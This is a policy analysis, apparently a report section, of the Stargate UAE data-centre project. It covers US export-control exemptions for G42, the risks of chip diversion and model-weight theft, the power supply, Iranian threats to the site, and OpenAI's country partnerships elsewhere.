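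A second system is meant to let American officials see how G42 uses the chips. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture". The UAE Embassy calls the system a pilot and says it tracks every workload cryptographically and checks in real time that only authorised users have access. After a meeting in late March, the State Department said only that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Helberg described the arrangement as voluntary, so it is a weaker safeguard than a published licence condition would be. The Emirati ambassador confirmed in May that the first batch of Nvidia chips had arrived.

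### The July 2026 exemption

On 10 July 2026 Washington went much further. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the UAE into a group of countries that receive favourable export treatment, citing its defence partnership with the United States and its help during the war with Iran. Some press coverage described advanced chips as licence-free for the whole country, a reading that the law firm Squire Patton Boggs corrected. The UAE still needs licences for them, except where the recipient and all end users are on an approved list:

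- **Emirati government agencies**, including the armed forces, have no expiry date. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify under this heading.
- **G42 and its cloud company Core42** are on the list until 6 April 2027.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**, among them OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, have no expiry date.

The rule sets no public limit on quantities. For MGX, which is not on the list, Commerce said it would review licence applications favourably.

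G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply again for approval, but the rule does not define that phrase. The Next Web says Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment. The requirement to become U.S. companies resembles Lehane's proposed condition on who controls the data centres. If G42 misses the deadline, Stargate UAE could continue because OpenAI and Oracle could still import chips under their own names, but they might have to rewrite whatever agreement now makes G42 the buyer.

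The exemption for government agencies departs furthest from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's promise in May 2025 that American companies would operate the data centres. An Emirati ministry can now import chips for a data centre that no American company runs. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, defended the new status as good for AI security and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate, according to Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. Supervised trade may well give Washington more information than a ban would, but that argument is stronger for G42, whose systems American officials may be able to monitor, than for the Emirati armed forces.

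### G42's record with China

Much of the distrust concerns what G42 did before 2024. The company filled its data centres with Huawei equipment, and its investment arm held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported a more serious allegation from a 2022 American intelligence assessment. According to Mattone's summary of the assessment, G42 had passed technology to Huawei that China then used to improve its PL-15 and PL-17 missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". The Biden administration had considered putting the company on the Entity List, the American export blacklist.

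If the assessment is right, G42 has already done something close to what the licences are meant to prevent. But outsiders can't check the assessment, which doesn't cover American AI chips and predates G42's promise to cut ties with China. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, G42 had cut those ties.

Critics also doubt that the Trump administration judged the matter on its merits. Four days before Trump's inauguration, entities linked to Sheikh Tahnoun, G42's chairman, bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. MGX later used the company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the July exemption corrupt and wanted Lutnick to testify about its security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).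 Helberg had rejected a similar charge in February, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. No investigation has found improper conduct. The money is still a reason to publish the licence conditions, since readers could then judge them without trusting either side's motives.

### Chip diversion and rented access

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that placing the largest clusters in Middle Eastern dictatorships would risk the theft of model weights, perhaps on China's behalf, and the seizure of the data centres. He thought even an unspoken threat would give the host country power over American AI. Critics of the 2025 deal also warned that chips could be diverted.

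Physically moving the chips to China would be hard to hide at a site like this, because inspectors can count racks. Renting them out is easier, because a Chinese company could train a model on chips in Abu Dhabi, perhaps through a subsidiary or front company, without any hardware crossing a border. The 2025 framework's promise to tighten customer checks was aimed at this risk, as is G42's monitoring system.

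A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this concern. It requires sellers to obtain a licence for advanced chips used in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because of the risk of diversion, the rule also introduced licence requirements for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore but not the UAE.

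This rule probably still applies to G42 despite its exemption. The July notice said that approved buyers remain subject to controls based on how they use the chips, and Morrison Foerster describes the November rule as such a control. The rule should therefore stop G42 from openly renting a large cluster to a Chinese company without a licence. A front company with no visible Chinese parent would be harder to detect.

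Enforcement depends on the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has few resources. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the bureau had layoffs and a $20 million budget cut in 2025, after years of reported understaffing. The think tank asked the bureau to state what security and reporting it requires of Gulf companies.

The danger is probably lower at Stargate UAE than elsewhere on the campus, because OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster and can see what runs on it. G42 may rent other capacity to its own customers, whom OpenAI's safeguards would not cover.

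### Theft of model weights

OpenAI published its security paper for the OpenAI for Countries programme on 17 May 2025, five days before it announced Stargate UAE. The paper does not mention Abu Dhabi. It sets out three kinds of protection, all concerned mainly with OpenAI's own models.

"Multilayered model security" combines physical protection with cryptography, security features built into the hardware, and "zero-trust" networks, which require every user and machine to prove its identity, even inside the network. A server needs the model's weights to answer a question, so the weights have to be on site. Encryption can protect them in storage and on the network, and suitable chips can protect them while they are in use. These measures make theft much harder for a hacker or a dishonest technician, but they give less assurance against a state that could hold the hardware for months and work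 on it undisturbed.

OpenAI also promises continuous oversight of everyone with access to its models, systems or intellectual property, and says nobody will gain access without its direct approval. This deals with the risk that G42 might choose the staff who handle the weights, but it can't stop the Emirati authorities from pressuring people who live in the country, including those OpenAI has approved.

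The most useful protection may be the risk review before each deployment, because a model that OpenAI never sends to Abu Dhabi can't be stolen from there. OpenAI acknowledges that some models could be too dangerous for certain locations under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from AI. But the paper gives no threshold for withholding a model and names no outside reviewer. OpenAI would make the decision while having an incentive to put a gigawatt of expensive chips to use.

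Microsoft accepted more outside involvement in its own deal with G42. Its 2024 investment came with a binding assurance agreement on cybersecurity and export controls, developed with the US and UAE governments. The deal also let Microsoft audit how G42 used Microsoft's technology. No public document extends those terms to Stargate UAE.

The risk of theft also depends on what the cluster is used for. The UAE promised "low latency inferencing", meaning quick answers for nearby users, and the Commerce Department described the campus as a base for serving the region. Neither statement rules out training, and GB300 systems can do both. A site used only for inference holds finished models. Training would add unfinished versions, the code and methods that produced them, and probably more engineers with deep access. For security purposes, the cluster is an inference site for now, but nothing made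 public would stop OpenAI from changing its use.

### The host's leverage

A week before the campus announcement, two fellows of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argued that the United States had freed itself from dependence on the region's oil and should not become dependent on it for AI. A host government can put pressure on an American company without stealing anything. It can delay a permit, restrict power or threaten to take over the site, and a company that relies on the capacity has a reason to give way.

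The UAE's leverage over OpenAI depends on its share of the company's computing capacity. The first 200 MW equals about a tenth of the 1.9 GW that OpenAI projected for 2025, and the full gigawatt equals more than half. But if OpenAI also completed the American Stargate programme, Stargate UAE would be only about a twelfth of the combined total. Delays in America would therefore increase the UAE's leverage even if nothing changed in Abu Dhabi. The leverage also depends on the type of work done there. During an interruption, OpenAI could send users' questions to other data centres if it had spare capacity, but it would find it harder to cope if a large training run were under way.

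Defenders of the agreement think the UAE will depend on the United States more than the reverse. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, quoted by the UAE Embassy, argued that Gulf data centres would be commercially and technically tied to American firms and would help the United States to outscale China. The UAE needs American permission for each new generation of chips, and would be unlikely to get it after seizing an American-run cluster. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, saw the same potential but warned that without good governance and sustained American leverage the projects could become "technically American, but strategically unaligned".

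The US government has the most leverage over G42 before the April 2027 deadline. It has less over Emirati government agencies, because their approval does not expire. It has little leverage once chips are in the country, because they would keep working for years without a new licence. OpenAI's security paper offers no plan for a seizure or a forced shutdown. Spare capacity elsewhere would be the best protection against both, and against an attack by Iran, which has threatened the site.

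## What had been built by late 2026, in the UAE and elsewhere

In mid-November 2026, the first phase of Stargate UAE was still due to start running before the end of the year. That 200 MW phase is a fifth of the cluster and 4% of the 5 GW campus planned around it. Elsewhere, OpenAI had signed agreements on several continents, most of them for far less computing capacity, and had paused its British project.

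### Construction in Abu Dhabi

In December 2025, cranes were working above long, low buildings in the desert, according to The Jakarta Post's *Oil rich UAE turns to AI to grease economy* (2025). The public deadline has not changed since. In June 2026, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase should be operating by the end of the year. In late October, G42 still expected the 200 MW in 2026 but gave no specific date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). A press release of 17 November, published by IT Business Net as *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), described the phase as "supposed to be live this year".

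Meeting the deadline would be an achievement, because Iran attacked the UAE in the meantime. State-backed companies kept building after taking steps to protect their workers at the height of the war, according to unnamed people cited in Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). But the partners could switch on a single hall and claim to have met the target, and the 35,000 chips that Washington licensed for G42 in November 2025 may not fill the whole phase. The amount of power that working chips draw would therefore be better evidence of progress than an opening ceremony.

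The first gigawatt will cost $30 billion, according to a Reuters report that The Straits Times published as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). That is about a third less than Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, and equal to the part of that estimate that covers computing hardware. Reuters gave no breakdown. Construction may be cheaper in Abu Dhabi, or the figure may exclude equipment that tenants buy themselves. The November press release put the cost at no more than $10 billion, which would not cover the chips.

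### Is there enough power?

Spare electricity was one of the UAE's attractions when Altman was looking for sites in 2024. The country used 173 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, including 3 TWh for data centres, according to Wood Mackenzie's *UAE data centre power demand to double by 2030*. Running continuously for a year, the first 200 MW would use about 1.8 TWh, or 1 per cent of the national total. The full gigawatt would use 8.8 TWh, or 5 per cent, and the 5 GW campus about 44 TWh, or 25 per cent. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, also put the campus at a quarter of current demand. If the 5 GW covers only the computers and not cooling, as IT Business Net assumed, the share would rise to about 30 per cent.

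These figures are upper limits, since no data centre runs at full power all year. Still, they don't fit the Wood Mackenzie forecast that planners have been using, which puts the electricity use of all the country's data centres at just over 6 TWh in 2030. The forecast increase of 3 TWh would supply about 340 MW of constant load, enough for the first phase of Stargate UAE but not the rest. Either the cluster will grow slowly or the forecast leaves most of it out. The second is quite likely, because Wood Mackenzie describes Stargate UAE as a $1.5 billion joint venture between Microsoft and G42, apparently confusing it with Microsoft's investment in G42.

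G42 says that nuclear, solar and gas plants will power the campus. The UAE's nuclear reactors supply 21 per cent of its electricity, or about 36 TWh a year, and the finished campus could use more than that. Solar power is growing fast but needs batteries to cover the night. Argus Media reported that the energy minister, Suhail al-Mazrouei, has warned that the country needs steady baseload power to avoid blackouts like the one in Spain and Portugal. Gas is the remaining option, but Petroleum Economist's *UAE studies AI power needs as high gas demand strains energy mix* described gas as already under pressure in 2025. In *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*, the lawyers Hundt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) write that faster data-centre growth may require extra gas turbines, and that Abu Dhabi's state power buyer, EWEC, may be planning some.

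The UAE can therefore probably supply Stargate UAE from a grid of its present size, but it would have to build new power stations to power the whole campus. Having one state-owned buyer helps, because it can sign the long contracts that finance new plants. But this arrangement also makes data-centre operators dependent on the state, because Emirati rules don't let them contract directly with an independent solar or wind developer, which they could do in the United States. OpenAI and its partners therefore can't easily arrange their own supply if the government's falls short.

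### The Iran war and the redesign

In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March Iran's attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later.

Iran then threatened OpenAI's site by name. In April, its armed forces released a video with a map that they said showed where Stargate UAE was being built, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public, but two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. Being close to a defended base may help protect the cluster from some attacks, but it also puts it beside one of Iran's main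 targets.

Emirati officials began to reconsider the campus soon after the first strikes. Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the plan, and four expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single ten-square-mile site. The first phase would go ahead in Abu Dhabi with some added protection. Officials were considering building some later facilities underground and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Three sources said the new design included drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming. Another mentioned blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

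G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its specifics were under "continuous review". OpenAI reported "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities". Neither answer contradicts the Reuters report, since a company can keep to its schedule for the first phase while the government revises the plans for the rest. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval, or how it would affect costs and dates.

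The damage weakens the argument for siting computing capacity in the Gulf. Before the war, critics of the UAE deal worried mostly about theft, diversion and pressure from the host, but an enemy with cheap drones can put a data centre out of service without any of these. The wartime blockade of the Strait of Hormuz also delayed hardware deliveries, according to DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026).

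Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told DW that the political risk had changed but "the fundamentals haven't changed", because the UAE still has energy, land and the will to build. He is right about the land and the will, but the new design would give up part of what made the Gulf attractive, the chance to build 5 GW in one place, quickly and cheaply. Each additional site needs its own grid connection, cooling, guards and air defence. Spreading the chips out would matter little for inference, since separate sites can answer separate users, but it would make the chips harder to use together for one large training run. American officials would also have more sites to inspect for diverted chips.

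The war made the UAE a more dangerous place for advanced chips, but it also made them easier to send there. Washington cited Emirati help against Iran when it relaxed its chip controls in July.

### OpenAI in Abu Dhabi's government and companies

On 2 November 2026 Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, and OpenAI signed four agreements. The state news agency's account, in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), gives the terms in outline:

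- **Government.** Abu Dhabi is turning a set of its regulations into a form that AI can read, so that OpenAI's models can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. Each assessment refers back to the rule behind it, and an official makes the final decision.
- **Energy.** The state oil company, ADNOC, will use OpenAI's models across its operations.
- **Investment.** The sovereign fund Mubadala will use them to look for opportunities and assess risk.
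- **Wider adoption.** Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will spend five years working with OpenAI to bring the models to businesses, schools and public bodies.

The permits project is furthest along, with a pilot already in use for food imports. It runs on chips in Emirati data centres, through a service OpenAI calls inference residency, and ADNOC's models will also run inside the country. OpenAI had therefore begun to deliver local AI to the Emirati state before anyone announced the opening of Stargate UAE. The state agency does not name the data centres, which may not be part of the new campus. Khazna, G42's data-centre company, already ran 230 MW across 25 Emirati sites in 2025, according to Petroleum Economist.

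This is good evidence of demand, but it does not show that the UAE needs a gigawatt. Checking food-import permits for one emirate takes very little computing power. The federal government's goal of having AI agents in half of its sectors, services and operations by 2028 might take much more. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, also hopes to sell AI services abroad and has spoken of reaching four billion people. EconoTimes pointed out that G42's announcement of the campus named no overseas customers and contained no revenue forecast.

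### Host, customer and possible investor

A month before the signings, OpenAI was discussing funding with some of the same people. MGX was considering an investment of up to $10 billion by a group of Emirati funds in a $30 billion round, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI had set its valuation at about $1.4 trillion before the new money. It declined to comment, and as of early November the talks had been reported but not confirmed.

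At that price, $10 billion would buy about 0.7 per cent of OpenAI, too little for a say in running it. But it would be a third of the round, which OpenAI would have trouble replacing at short notice. The UAE would therefore have more influence while OpenAI was raising money than between rounds.

The three roles give Abu Dhabi different interests. As host, it wants the data centre full and under its protection. As a customer, it wants low prices and models fitted to its rules. As an investor, it wants OpenAI to be profitable and trusted elsewhere, so it has reason not to demand anything that would embarrass the company. Some of the same people and institutions are involved in more than one role. Sheikh Tahnoun chairs both G42 and MGX, and Mubadala, which helped to found MGX, is now an OpenAI customer.

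If OpenAI refused an Emirati request that broke its policies, both sides would have something to lose. MGX's stakes in the rival developers Anthropic and xAI would reduce the UAE's loss.

### OpenAI for Countries against its own goals

OpenAI for Countries began with a goal of ten projects. The programme had five elements: local data centres, customised ChatGPT, security controls, start-up funds and investment in Stargate. The main agreements since then vary widely in size and in how firm they are.

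| Country | Announced | Capacity promised | How binding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | May 2025 | 1 GW | Contract not public | First 200 MW still due in mid-November 2026 |
| Norway | July 2025 | 230 MW, perhaps rising to 520 MW | OpenAI named as first customer | Microsoft reportedly took over OpenAI's intended capacity in April 2026 |
| United Kingdom | July and September 2025 | 8,000 chips, perhaps rising to 31,000 | Non-binding memorandum with the government | Paused in April 2026 |
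| Germany | September 2025 | 4,000 chips, for the public sector | Partnership with the software company SAP | Launch planned for 2026 |
| South Korea | October 2025 | Two data centres, reportedly starting at 20 MW | Memorandum and letters of intent | Planned as of October 2025 |
| Argentina | October 2025 | Up to 500 MW | Letter of intent | Planned as of October 2025 |
| Australia | December 2025 | A large campus in Sydney | Memorandum with the operator NextDC | Planned as of December 2025 |
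| India | February 2026 | 100 MW, perhaps rising to 1 GW | Agreement with the Tata group | Planned as of February 2026 |
| Chile | November 2026 | No investment set | Non-binding | Signed |

OpenAI has announced nearly ten projects, but a letter of intent does not commit anyone to build, and the agreements differ in size by a factor of about 100. The first 8,000 chips in Britain would need only about 16 MW, based on IT Business Net's figure of about 140 kilowatts for a 72-chip Nvidia GB300 system. Stargate UAE is the largest firm plan, and India could match it only if Tata and OpenAI expand their first 100 MW tenfold.

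Stargate UK shows how little a political announcement guarantees. OpenAI presented the project in September 2025, during a state visit by President Trump, as a way to run its models in Britain for public services, finance and national security. Seven months later it paused the project, blaming energy costs and the regulatory environment, and said it would go ahead when conditions allowed long-term investment. The reasons are credible, since electricity is a large running cost and British industry pays some of the highest prices in the developed world. But prices were already high when OpenAI announced the project, so it either misjudged a known cost or became more careful with its money.

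The contrast with Abu Dhabi is awkward for a programme founded on democratic AI. OpenAI stopped building in an allied democracy because of electricity prices and regulation, but continued in a monarchy under threat of missile attack. Cheap energy, state money and quick approval seem to have mattered more than the system of government.

OpenAI has made less progress on the other elements. The UAE promised to invest in American data centres, but most of the later agreements did not require such investment. In Greece, OpenAI backed an accelerator, a training scheme for young companies, which is much cheaper than a national fund. OpenAI has made more progress with customised ChatGPT, mainly in schools.

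### From data centres to adoption

George Osborne, a former British finance minister, took charge of the programme around the start of 2026. The emphasis also moved from hosting chips in a country to getting more of its people to use OpenAI's product. In January OpenAI told governments that most countries used only a fraction of what AI could already do. It also launched Education for Countries, which offers ChatGPT and training to schools and universities, with Estonia, Greece, Kazakhstan and the UAE among the first members. Its February paper on localisation described a version of ChatGPT adapted to the curriculum of Estonian students.

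The move is incomplete, since OpenAI announced the Indian data-centre deal in the same month as the localisation paper. It makes practical sense because a school system can start using ChatGPT within months, without an export licence, power station or multibillion-dollar loan, and OpenAI gains users whether or not a local data centre follows. The Chilean agreement fits the same pattern.

Adoption deals also serve OpenAI's geopolitical aim of getting more of the world to use American AI. They do less to support its claim that a country's first choice is hard to undo, because a school can change chatbots when its subscription ends, whereas a ministry will be reluctant to abandon a data centre after spending billions on it.

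### Whether hosting gives a country control

OpenAI and its partners often describe local data centres as sovereign AI, meaning capacity that a country hosts or controls itself. A local data centre keeps data under national jurisdiction, the benefit Khazna emphasises in Arab News' *Oil to algorithms*. It can also keep a service running if the country's links abroad fail. But hosting differs from control, because it does not let the country inspect the model, retrain it or keep using it after a dispute with OpenAI.

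Critics say local data centers don't end dependence on foreign technology. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Arab News that Gulf states would remain dependent on American chips. Fatima Abu Salem, a computer scientist at the American University of Beirut, told DW that much of the region relies on models, algorithms and benchmarks from elsewhere, which makes it "a consumer rather than a primary producer". American law can also oblige a US company to hand over data it controls, even when the servers are abroad.

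OpenAI's answer, as Jason Kwon put it in 2025, is that it supplies the engine and the country steers. A government can choose where to use OpenAI's models, adapt them to its language and curriculum, and keep the data in the country. This may be enough for most public services, and few countries could afford to train a leading model themselves. OpenAI has also released open-weight models, which a country can download and run without further permission, though they are less capable than its best ones.

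Britain could not make OpenAI finish a data centre that British ministers had welcomed as sovereign capacity. The UAE is better protected because it has its own developers and money. Its AI university released an open reasoning model, K2 Think, in September 2025, although independent researchers told DW that its makers had overstated its performance. For a country without such resources, the cheapest protection is probably to buy from several suppliers and build its services so that it can switch models.
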